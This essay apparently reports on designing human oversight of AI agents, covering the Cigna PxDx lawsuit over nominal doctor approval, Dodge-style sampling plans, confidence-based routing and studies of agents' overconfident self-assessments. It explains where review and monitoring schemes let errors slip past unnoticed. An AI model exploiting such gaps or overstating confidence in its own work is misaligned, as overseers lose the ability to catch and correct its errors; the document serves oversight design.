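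Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The health plans promised a decision by a medical director, and Cigna argued that it had kept that promise because medical directors operated the system. Drozd disagreed, holding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language. He also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of California's older rule that only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. He observed that doctors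 who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

The ruling settles a question of interpretation, but not whether Cigna's doctors behaved as the plaintiffs allege. The judge looked at evidence on one question of fact, and Cigna won. A Cigna medical officer swore that three of the six plaintiffs, including the named plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had never had claims denied through PxDx, and the plaintiffs produced no evidence to contradict this. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves, because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but allowed them to amend the complaint. Three plaintiffs could continue with the claim that Cigna breached its duty to plan members, and two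 of those three could also continue with the claim under California's unfair competition law.

In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm and denied the paragraph of the complaint containing the 1.2-second figure. It admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary. That admission makes it harder to present the process as mere code-matching, but it doesn't show how long any doctor spent on a claim.

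The case has not reached trial. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and two plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share documents and witnesses.

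### When approval is only nominal

Both critics and defenders of mandatory approval can cite the Cigna allegations. If the allegations are true, the requirement for a doctor produced little more than a signature on each denial, and van Terheyden received a letter that implied a medical judgement. Kasneci and Kasneci call such arrangements "fictional human oversight". Nominal approval lets a firm believe, or tell its regulator, that it already has a human check, whereas a firm that openly let software decide would know that it had none and might build another safeguard.

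Nominal approval can also make a worsening process look like it is improving. Naito points out that an institution sees only the errors its reviewers detect. Suppose the retailer's team formally approves all 20,000 refunds a day, of which 200 are wrong. If hurried clerks start catching a tenth of the errors instead of half, the number they report falls from 100 a day to 20. A manager may conclude that the agent has become five times as reliable and give the clerks even less time.

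Naito cites research on patent examiners that suggests how this works among skilled staff. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for each application, she still reviews every one, but she searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Defenders reply that this is an argument against pretending to review. Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to test whether reviewers have real power. They propose setting a minimum time for safety-critical decisions, giving reviewers the underlying evidence, and checking afterwards whether anyone was able to change an outcome. They warn that a high approval rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the review is ceremonial. Courts can apply a similar test, and Drozd's reading of the plans shows that a firm may not get legal credit for merely providing an approval button. However, defenders who make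 this reply must give up on approval wherever there aren't the resources to do it properly.

Naito states the constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items that need review, *L* here is the reviewer's time for each, and *C* is the total time available. At 20,000 refunds a day, the retailer's load is 50 times its capacity. Naito proposes limiting what enters the queue. Hiring helps for a while, but if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the team once offsets only 2.6 years of growth. His model is meant for institutions such as patent offices, where anyone may submit as much as they like, and he hasn't calibrated it on real data. A company that deploys its own agent has more control because it can give the agent fewer cases.

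Defenders of approval therefore have to decide which actions are consequential before they count their reviewers. Suppose that 5% of the retailer's refunds, or 1,000 a day, exceed the $200 break-even. Reviewing them takes about 33 staff hours, and the team has 13. The firm could hire people for the other 20 hours, and if those payments are unrecoverable, each review is worth more than it costs. Or it could raise the threshold until only 400 refunds qualify and still describe its policy as approval of every consequential action. Raising the threshold has a lower immediate cost, but it leaves 600 refunds a day unreviewed that a person should see by the firm's own calculation.

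## The case for reducing the sample in steps as the record grows

The retailer drifted to a 2% sample without anyone deciding that the agent was good enough to need less checking. Supporters of a stepped taper want firms to make that decision deliberately, based on the agent's record. The firm checks every action at first, cuts the sample after a long enough run of good work, and restores full review soon after errors reappear. Factories have used such rules since the 1940s, so statisticians already know a good deal about how they perform.

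### Dodge's plan of 1943

Harold Dodge, a quality engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, devised the first such plan for goods coming off a continuous production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out its two steps:

1. Check every item until *i* in a row are free of error, then go to step 2.
2. Check only a random fraction *f* of the items. On finding an error, return to step 1.

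Inspectors replace any bad item they find with a good one. At the retailer, a clerk who found a wrong refund would correct it.

Suppose that a constant share *p* of cases is wrong. Each stretch of full checking then lasts, on average,

*u* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)^*i*)

cases. During sampling, the chance that a case is both wrong and in the sample is *f* × *p*, so a stretch of sampling lasts *v* = 1/(*fp*) cases on average. Reviewers read all of the first stretch and a fraction *f* of the second. The long-run share checked is therefore

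*F* = (*u* + *fv*) / (*u* + *v*) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*).

The errors that remain are all in cases nobody checked, so the error rate after correction is *p*(1 − *F*).

Suppose an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, with *i* = 100 and *f* = 10%. Full checking lasts about 173 cases on average, rather than 100, because each error restarts the count. Sampling then lasts an average of 1,000 cases, of which reviewers read 100. Over both phases, reviewers read 273 of every 1,173 cases, or 23%, and 0.77% of all refunds stay wrong.

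| Wrong before review | Share checked | Still wrong after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 3% | 70% | 0.90% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The last column rises and then falls because a bad agent seldom produces 100 clean cases in a row, so it spends most of its time under full review. The column peaks at about 1.09%, when roughly 2.1% of cases are wrong. Dodge called this peak the average outgoing quality limit. A firm can choose the limit and then find values of *i* and *f* that achieve it, without knowing the agent's error rate.

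A run of 100 cases without an error is fairly weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of such a run in any given 100 cases, and one that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance. Dodge's plan can tolerate some lucky runs because reviewers keep sampling and return to full review when they find a single error. If they sample a fraction *f* of cases, they miss 1/*f* − 1 errors on average before they find one, whatever the agent's error rate. That is nine errors at a 10% sampling rate, 49 at 2% and 99 at 1%, or about twice as many if reviewers catch only half the errors in the cases they check. The firm can therefore set its minimum sampling rate by deciding how many wrong refunds it could accept before anyone noticed a problem.

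### Rules for stepping down and back up

Hryniewicz considers the immediate return to full checking the weakest point of the plan, because the inspectors' workload keeps jumping. The retailer's team would need about three and a half hours to read 173 refunds, and if the agent worked round the clock, some 2,900 more would arrive in the meantime. The firm would have to hold those refunds, let them through unchecked or slow the agent down.

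Dodge and his colleague Torrey relaxed the rule in 1951. After one error, inspectors keep sampling at the same rate and return to full checking only if they find another within the next *k* items, where *k* usually equals *i*. This avoids overreacting to an isolated mistake but responds slowly to a sudden collapse in quality. In a further version, inspectors therefore check the next four items after an error and return to full checking if any is bad.

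Other statisticians added more levels, which brings the plan closer to a taper. With *f* = 30%, for example, inspectors might go from checking everything to 30%, then 9%, then 2.7%, moving down a level after each clean run. In the original 1955 version, an error at one of the lower rates sends them back up one level, while in a stricter version any error sends them straight back to full checking. Hryniewicz also describes a US military standard that limits how long full checking may continue. If inspectors reach the limit without a clean run, they suspend inspection until someone has taken corrective action. A firm that uses agents needs a similar limit, or a bad agent can stay under full review indefinitely while clerks do the work it was meant to do.

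For goods that arrive in batches, inspectors draw a sample from each batch and reject the batch if the sample contains too many defects. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) has them start at a level called normal inspection. They switch to tightened inspection if they reject two batches out of five or fewer in a row, and return to normal after accepting five in a row. They can move from normal to reduced inspection after accepting ten batches in a row, provided that the samples contained few enough defects and production is steady. One rejected batch or irregular production returns them to normal inspection. If they reject five batches during tightened inspection, sampling stops until the producer has corrected the problem. A later military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires the producer to correct the cause of the defects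 before tightened inspection can end.

Vandenbemden (2026) traces the current international standard back to these military rules in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*. The standard's third edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so refunds are a plausible use. The new edition adds a further reduction called skip-lot sampling, in which inspectors accept some randomly chosen batches without inspecting them. In its separate standard on skip-lot sampling, ISO intends the method for suppliers with a satisfactory quality assurance system and effective controls of their own.

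Skip-lot sampling suits an agent less well than the other rules. If the retailer treated each day's refunds as a batch, it would leave whole days unread and could miss a fault that lasted one afternoon. Reading a few refunds every day costs the firm no more and avoids those gaps.

### A taper for an agent

Published guidance on agents follows the same pattern but gives fewer numbers. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time, with a separate record for each class of action. She argues that hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that the same agent can safely replace passwords and access keys. The Department of Defense similarly applies its switching rules separately to each class of defect. The retailer could in principle review fewer files for wrong amounts than for leaks of personal data, but a clerk who has opened a file can look for both, so the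 most serious kind of error would determine the sampling rate.

Jarmak wants the record to cover every action the agent proposes, including those reviewers reject or never answer, along with any changes reviewers make and any later reversal. Approvals alone can mislead. If a reviewer approves every database query after correcting its date range, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent would repeat the mistake every time it worked alone. She cites one practitioner's proposal to give an agent more authority once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports the figure. At the retailer, that threshold would let the firm cut review while clerks were still correcting one refund in twenty, or 1,000 a day at full volume.

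Some actions would always need human approval. Jarmak includes irreversible actions with wide effects in this group, because a severe failure may be too rare for any local record to rule out. If an error occurs once in 50,000 cases, there is about a 99.8% chance that it won't appear in a run of 100. For other work, the sampling rate would never fall to zero, so reviewers would still get some evidence. Reid and colleagues, like Mitchell and colleagues, also want people to keep doing some of the work themselves.

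This table shows how the retailer might combine these rules, with invented figures for three kinds of refund. The last two columns use Dodge's formula, except that people approve every refund to a new account.

| Kind of refund | Cases a day | Clean run needed | Minimum rate | Reviews a day if 0.1% are wrong | Reviews a day if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within policy, to the original card | 18,400 | 100 | 1% | 203 | 494 |
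| Exceptions to the returns policy | 1,500 | 100 | 5% | 82 | 189 |
| To a new account | 100 | None | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 20,000 | | | 385 | 783 |

The team can do 400 reviews a day, which is enough on average if the agent gets one refund in a thousand wrong. At one in a hundred, the same rules require nearly twice that many, so the firm must hire, improve the agent or give it fewer cases. Defenders of a stepped taper would see it as an advantage that reviews increase with errors, since under the drift to 2% the sample stays the same size whatever the agent's error rate. But the rules work only if managers accept the extra work. A manager who responds to a backlog by lowering the minimum rate is again basing the sample on case volume.

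Jarmak leaves most of these numbers to the firm, giving no standard length for a clean run and no minimum sampling rate. Her ladder is meant for deciding when an agent may act without approval, so using it to set the size of a later sample goes a little beyond her advice. By her own account, the method is based on one practitioner's article and one controlled study of whether people understand what an agent is doing. Neither tested whether organisations that use such a ladder have fewer harmful errors.

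Reid and colleagues raise the broader idea of assessing an agent like an apprentice, by accumulating evidence that it is fit for the job. They present this as an open question and note that an employer cannot hold an AI system to account as it would an apprentice.

### Starting again after a change

An agent's record is evidence about the version that produced it. Jarmak says that changing the model, the prompts or the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its actions) reopens the question the record was meant to settle. In a stepped taper, that means returning to full review. The firm should also return to full review when it gives the agent a new tool or changes its returns policy, since an agent that behaves exactly as before may be wrong under the new policy.

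Restarting full review after each change takes little staff time for common cases. If the new version gets 0.1% of refunds wrong, reviewers need to check about 105 cases to see 100 correct refunds in a row, which takes three and a half staff hours. But a kind of refund that comes up 15 times a day needs at least a week to produce 100 examples, so a firm that edits its prompt every few days would never leave full review for that kind. This gives the people who maintain the agent a reason to call their edits minor.

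The firm could limit the reset to the cases that an edit is likely to affect. That is reasonable for a new payment tool that the agent uses only for bank transfers. It is riskier for a change of model or a rewritten prompt, because a language model may respond differently in cases the editor didn't consider. A firm that rents its model may also not know when the supplier has altered it. The firm has to rely on the minimum sample to detect unannounced changes, and at a 1% rate an average of 99 errors get through before one is sampled.

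### Agents on Dodge's assumptions

Dodge assumed that each item has the same chance of being bad and that one bad item doesn't make another more likely. Derman, Johns and Lieberman define a process in statistical control by these two conditions in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*. Agents can violate both. Customers change what they ask for, and Reid and colleagues warn that interacting agents adapt to each other, so their behaviour shifts over time.

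Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the errors left behind when quality is unstable, though the limit is different. Hryniewicz gives it as

(1/*f* − 1) / (1/*f* + *i*).

With *f* = 10% and *i* = 100, the limit rises from 1.09% to 8.2%. The formula describes a producer who makes only good items during full checking and only bad ones during sampling. On average, nine bad items pass unchecked before inspectors catch the tenth. The producer then makes 100 good items and the cycle repeats, leaving nine bad items in every 110.

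Hryniewicz calls these conditions hardly realistic, and another statistician, White, compared the producer to an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. That criticism is fair for a factory, but a refund desk does face people trying to outsmart it. Fraudsters who had found a message that fooled the agent could wait until refunds started arriving instantly, which would suggest that clerks were no longer approving each one, and then send many requests at once. They would probably do less damage than the demon, since honest customers would also be sending requests and the fraudsters could only guess at the sampling rate. Still, the retailer shouldn't rely on the 1.09% figure for the kinds of refund that attract fraud.

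A more ordinary problem is that an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misreads one clause of the returns policy, it may get every case under that clause wrong and every other case right. A run of 100 simple returns then gives almost no evidence of how the agent handles that clause. Separate schedules help if the firm has divided its cases into the right categories, but it may discover those categories only after something has gone wrong.

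Repetition also makes errors easier to trace once a reviewer has found one. Hryniewicz describes a plan by Derman and colleagues in which inspectors draw one item from each group of 1/*f* items. If it is bad, they check the rest of its group before returning to full checking of new items. The retailer can look beyond neighbouring cases because its logs let a clerk pull up every past refund that involved the same clause. This search may find most of the errors that the sample missed.

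Dodge also assumes that inspectors miss nothing. In practice, an error that a reviewer overlooks counts towards the clean run, so inattentive reviewers bring the sample down faster than careful ones. To address this, Jarmak proposes linking later outcomes to the original decision. If a customer's complaint shows that an approved refund was wrong, the firm should correct the record and, if necessary, reverse the reduction in review. This works only for errors that somebody reports, and a customer who was refunded too much may not report it.

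Factory rules also depend partly on how producers respond to them. ISO says its scheme aims to put "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to maintain quality. This pressure doesn't work on an agent, but it might work on the people who maintain the agent if a return to full review costs their department money. Without that pressure, clerks may keep correcting the same mistake while nobody fixes the instruction that causes it. The military requirement to fix the cause before relaxing inspection therefore matters more for agents than for factories.

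### Sampling as an alarm

There is also an economic objection to the whole approach. Where the error rate is constant and known, Hryniewicz shows that the cheapest policy is to check either everything or nothing. The break-even error rate is

*p*_B = cost of a check / (cost of an error that gets through − cost of correcting one).

Suppose a check costs $1, correcting an error is free and the retailer loses the full amount of a wrong refund. Checking then breaks even at an error rate of 2.5% for $40 refunds and about 0.11% for $900 ones. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, a 10% sample wastes money on both, because the checks on $40 refunds cost more than they save and the $900 refunds it skips would have been worth checking.

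Defenders can reply that nobody knows the agent's error rate well enough to do this, and that the rate can change suddenly. Hryniewicz agrees that sampling can be worthwhile when quality moves back and forth across the break-even rate. So the instability that weakens Dodge's guarantee is also the main reason to sample. On this view, the sample is valuable mainly as a warning that the error rate has risen. The errors that clerks correct along the way add little to its value, since Dodge's plan removes only 23% of the errors in the 1% example.

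If the sample is mainly an alarm, returning to full review after any single error is a crude way to use it. Hryniewicz prefers a running total. After each sample, the reviewer adds the number of errors found and subtracts a fixed allowance, never letting the total fall below zero. Full review returns when the total passes a threshold. The effect of an isolated error soon fades, but several errors close together push the total past the threshold. In worked examples by the statistician Bourke, a related scheme switched between sampling and full checking much less often than Dodge's early plans did for the same outgoing quality limit. For a team that can do 400 reviews a day, fewer false alarms could keep managers from making exceptions to the rules.

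## The case for sending people only the doubtful cases

A random 2% sample of the retailer's refunds contains only about four of the day's 200 errors, so reviewers spend most of their time on correct refunds. Supporters of confidence-based routing would instead give them the 400 refunds most likely to be wrong, judged by the agent's confidence scores. If those 400 included 50 of the day's errors, reviewers who catch half of the errors they see would catch 25 a day instead of two, for the same wages. The firm could also hold those 400 refunds until a clerk approves them and pay the other 19,600 immediately, which would give it much of the benefit of pre-action approval without making every customer wait.

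### Where to set the threshold

A review saves the same amount here as in pre-action approval: the chance of error *p*, times the reviewer's detection rate *c*, times the cost of an error *L*. If the review costs *r*, it pays when

*p* > *r* / (*cL*).

For a complicated refund, a review might cost $4 and an undetected error $500. A reviewer who catches every error should then see any case with more than a 0.8% chance of error. If she catches only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 1.6%, and if she catches a tenth, it rises to 8%. A weaker reviewer should therefore see fewer cases, although a manager who learns that reviewers are missing errors may be tempted to order more reviews.

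The threshold also falls as the amount at stake rises, so a single confidence threshold for all refunds would send people too many small ones or too few large ones.

If more refunds qualify than the team can read, the team should review those with the largest expected saving. The firm then also knows that hiring more reviewers would save more than it costs, which it would not learn if it set its threshold to hit a target volume.

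### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

In 1970 Chow worked out when a classification program should decline to answer. It should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for declining, measured as a fraction of the penalty for a mistake. Researchers now call this selective prediction and judge it with a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the automation rate, and risk is the share of automated cases that the program gets wrong. If the retailer automates only the refunds with the highest confidence scores, coverage is low and risk should be low too. As it lowers the confidence threshold, coverage rises and more errors get through. If the curve stays low until coverage is nearly complete, the errors are concentrated among the lowest-scoring cases. If the curve is flat, the firm might as well choose cases for review at random.

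Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every referral, however good or bad the person is at that kind of case. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes the person's ability into account. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the system should hand over a case only when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. The threshold *r*/(*cL*) is the special case of this rule in which the reviewer catches the same share of every kind of error.

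This can make a less doubtful case more worth reviewing than a more doubtful one. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong about whether a photograph shows real damage, and a clerk looking at the same photograph would catch only one such error in twenty. With the $500 loss, her review saves $2.50 on average and costs $4. If the agent has only a 2% chance of misreading a delivery date, but she would catch nine in ten of those errors, reviewing the date saves $9 on average, so the firm should send her that case instead.

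To match cases to reviewers, a firm needs to know what each reviewer is good at. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) estimate this with a method called DeCCaF. Most of them work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. One model estimates whether the automatic decision is right, and another estimates whether each reviewer would judge the case correctly. An optimiser then assigns the whole batch to minimise the cost of errors without overloading anyone. DeCCaF needs only one reviewer's opinion per training case, which an ordinary review queue already produces, whereas some earlier methods needed every reviewer's opinion on every case. In tests on fraud alerts with nine synthetic analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The analysts were synthetic because large public datasets with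 several reviewers per case are scarce.

Alves and colleagues also warn against methods that train the software to specialise in the cases it will keep and ignore its mistakes on the rest. The software then performs worst on the cases it must settle when reviewers are off sick.

Reviewers get tired as well as run out of hours. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that decides which cases to send a reviewer based partly on how many they have already handled in the session. It might send someone a hard case while they are fresh but leave a similar case to the software near the end of their shift. In tests on four image collections, FALCON was more accurate than other deferral methods at every automation rate. The reviewers in these tests were simulated too. On one collection, their accuracy peaked at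 80–100% after a short warm-up and could fall to 40–50% as they handled more cases. The researchers chose those accuracy curves and let reviewers recover only between sessions, so the tests can't show whether breaks during a session would help as much as better routing.

With an agent, timing matters too. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs can be equally likely to fail when only one can still be rescued. In one, the agent is unsure which of two orders a customer means, and a short question would settle it. In the other, it has already paid the wrong account. A single risk score would be the same for both. Ranking by risk is the best policy only if stepping in does more good in riskier cases, which may not be true for agents. At a minimum, the retailer needs its score before the payment step.

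### Sixteen agents and 750 clinical audits

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence-based routing by running 16 agent systems on the same 750 clinical audits. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published the paper in September 2026. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answered yes or no, or reported that the data were missing or medically ambiguous, and stated its confidence as a percentage. The routing policy accepted any answer at or above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a person.

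The researchers split the cases at random into two sets of 375. They chose each system's threshold on one set, froze it, and tested it on the other, so that a threshold couldn't pass merely by fitting the cases they had used to choose it. They measured the reliability of the agent and the reviewers together:

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate).

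Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right in 90% of the cases they received; no clinician reviewed the answers. They chose each threshold to reach five percentage points above the target, as a margin. A threshold passed only if the system's lower 95% confidence bound on the test set met the target itself. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of thresholds passed with the margin and only 46% without it. A firm that tunes its threshold on last month's cases without a margin may therefore miss its target next month.

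The table shows seven of the systems at a target of 76%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Share reviewed if reviewers succeed 90% of the time | Share reviewed if they succeed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
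| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was practically unrelated to AUROC, which measures how well confidence distinguishes mistakes from correct answers.

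Chatrath and colleagues don't compare these figures with random review, but their formula allows a rough comparison. A firm that picked cases at random would have to review about 48% of GPT-5.4's answers and 49% of Sonnet 5's to reach 81%, the target plus the margin. Routing by confidence therefore cut reviews by roughly a fifth for GPT-5.4 and two-fifths for Sonnet 5. These reductions are useful but far smaller than the improvement the retailer hoped for, from two errors caught to 25.

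Small differences in the table mean little, because a threshold can fall only between confidence values that a system uses. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax-M3 and was just as accurate, but its nearest threshold overshot the target by 11 points and nearly doubled the amount of human review. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values in all 750 cases. None gave a workable threshold, so it passed only by sending every case to people.

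The reviewers' assumed success rate matters as much as the choice of agent. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the exercise for 31 targets. When they lowered the assumed rate from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%, and people had to review everything in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 also widened to 27 points, though it shrank to less than two when reviewers were assumed to be perfect.

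This result differs from the earlier one, that weaker reviewers justify fewer reviews, because the two calculations have different goals. The threshold *r*/(*cL*) minimises cost, while Chatrath and colleagues calculate how much review is needed to reach a fixed reliability target. A firm with a fixed target needs more reviews if its reviewers are poor. If they are poor because they are overworked, as in the simulation in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), the extra cases could reduce reliability further.

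Part of the jump also comes from the safety margin. When reviewers succeed 80% of the time, a 76% target requires a threshold that reaches 81% on the first set of cases, which is more than reviewers could achieve by handling every case. Sonnet 5's original threshold, which sent 29.6% of cases to reviewers, would have passed the final test if reviewers succeeded at least 67.7% of the time. For GPT-5.4's original threshold, the minimum was 80.5%.

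Even so, 90% is a lot to expect of reviewers. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about half of the answers that Sonnet 5 sent for review were wrong. To get 90% of those answers right, reviewers would have to correct about four in five of the errors without spoiling any correct answers. Meeting the 76% target would still leave nearly a quarter of the audits wrong. These results are more useful for comparing agents than for judging whether any of them was ready to work in a hospital.

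### Do low scores go with errors?

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the agent how sure it is. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* with three models that were current in early 2026. Each model attempted 100 programming tasks, and a second copy of the model then inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

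| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Across all the ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher. A firm that accepted every task at or above 70% without human review would have missed most of the failures.

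Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to fix. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 60% of the time, the firm can treat 90% as 60%. The cost formula needs this correction because *p* must be a real probability. But the correction leaves the cases in the same order, so a team that can review only 400 refunds will review the same 400 as before. The low AUROC figures are a more serious problem, because rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

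Kaddour and colleagues found this distinction when they told the inspecting copy to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the work was correct. The share of failed tasks with confident estimates fell from 72% to 45%, at a little over twice the cost. However, GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount on good and bad work, and an ordinary statistical correction would have done better. Claude and Gemini lowered theirs more on bad work, and Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though with only 100 tasks, chance could explain that improvement.

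The newer models in the clinical audits did better, with AUROCs of about 0.56 to 0.71. Reviewers who checked the least confident half of Sonnet 5's answers would have seen about 70% of its errors. For GPT-5.4 they would have seen about 62%, compared with 50% for a random half. The remaining errors were in answers the models gave with higher confidence.

Other information can be more useful than confidence for choosing which cases to review. When the agents in those audits answered yes, they were right 86% of the time, compared with only 34% when they judged a record medically ambiguous. Their average confidence differed much less, at 89% and 80%. A hospital could reasonably have a doctor review every "ambiguous" verdict, whatever the stated confidence, just as the retailer might have a clerk check every refund to a new account.

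A firm can also run the agent several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of doubt. This costs more, and the extra runs must stop before paying the customer. It exposes guesses better than misunderstandings, since an agent that has misread the returns policy may misread it the same way every time. Different models can also agree and be wrong. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict, before starting work, whether they would succeed, all three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

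The record of the run may contain better clues, such as signs that the agent became less stable as it went on. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a separate model on features of the whole run instead of relying on the agent's own statement. Lin and colleagues report that this approach produced calibrated scores on eight benchmarks. In their own experiments, with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling early and late estimates also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

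Combining the scores for a case's steps can give the wrong score for the case. Suppose each of the ten steps in a refund has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the refund is right only if all ten are. If the errors never occur together, 10% of refunds are wrong. If they always occur together, because one misreading spoils every step, only 1% are. With a review threshold of 1.6%, every refund would go to a person in the first situation and none would in the second, though the step scores are perfectly calibrated in both.

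Training a model to state its confidence may help more than changing how it is asked. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating a confidence at each step that matched whether the whole task succeeded. On recorded runs from text games and a simulated shopping site, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. In live play on one of the games, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 points to under 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. These are simple environments with a clear win or loss, so it is too early to expect the same results in work such as handling refunds.

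A random sample of 400 refunds would contain about four of the day's 200 errors. If the scores of right and wrong refunds both follow bell curves with the same spread, the 400 lowest-scoring refunds would contain about nine errors at an AUROC of 0.60, 16 at 0.68, and a little over 50 at 0.85. So a score like Sonnet 5's would quadruple the errors that reviewers see, but the gain imagined at the start of this section would require a score at the top of Hathidara's range.

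Even that estimate extrapolates from agents that fail much more often than the retailer's, which is wrong in 1% of cases. The agents in the clinical audits got at least 24% of cases wrong, and those in the programming tests failed most of the time. The retailer's threshold of 1.6% corresponds to 98.4% confidence, and an agent that reports whole percentages, or reports 100% most of the time, can't sort cases accurately around that threshold. An agent that rarely fails may also make few obvious errors, so that it is confident in a larger share of the errors it still makes.

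### Errors above the threshold

If people review only low-scoring cases, the firm stops learning about the rest. Suppose the retailer's clerks read the 400 lowest-scoring refunds and catch all 50 errors among them. The other 150 errors are among the 19,600 refunds that nobody opened. From the reviews alone, the day's error rate could be anything from 0.25%, if every unread refund was right, to more than 98%, if every one was wrong.

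Reviewing only the doubtful cases undermines the threshold. The firm set the threshold by estimating how often high-scoring cases are wrong, and it now collects no evidence on that. If a change to the returns policy makes the agent confidently wrong about a whole class of refunds, the reviewers' results stay the same. If the agent merely becomes more confident, errors move above the threshold, the reviewers find fewer of them, and a manager may conclude that the agent has improved and relax the threshold further. Retraining the score doesn't help when the new labels all come from the doubtful cases. Medical statisticians have known a version of this problem since at least 1983, when Begg and Greenes used the term "verification bias" to describe how a diagnostic test can look misleadingly good or bad if doctors mostly verify the patients who test positive.

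The remedy is to review some high-scoring cases at random, which shows what happens above the threshold. In the earlier example, clerks review the 300 lowest-scoring refunds each day and 100 drawn at random from the rest. If the 300 contain 44 errors, the clerks see about five fewer errors a day than if they had read the 400 lowest-scoring refunds.

The firm must then weight the results. Suppose that in ten days the clerks find 440 errors among 3,000 doubtful refunds and eight among 1,000 drawn at random from the other 197,000. The random sample's error rate of 0.8% suggests that about 1,576 of those 197,000 refunds are wrong. Adding the 440 already found gives roughly 2,016 errors in 200,000 refunds, or 1%. Without weighting, the rate would appear to be 11%, or 448 errors in 4,000 reviews. More than three-quarters of the estimated errors are above the threshold.

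Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested this kind of estimate in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026). They divided models' answers to multiple-choice questions into confidence bands 20 points wide, checked a random sample from every band, and weighted each band's result by its share of all answers. This works even when the confidence figures are inaccurate. If an agent reports 95% confidence when 60% would be accurate, its answer goes into the wrong band, but the random sample still shows how often answers in that band are right.

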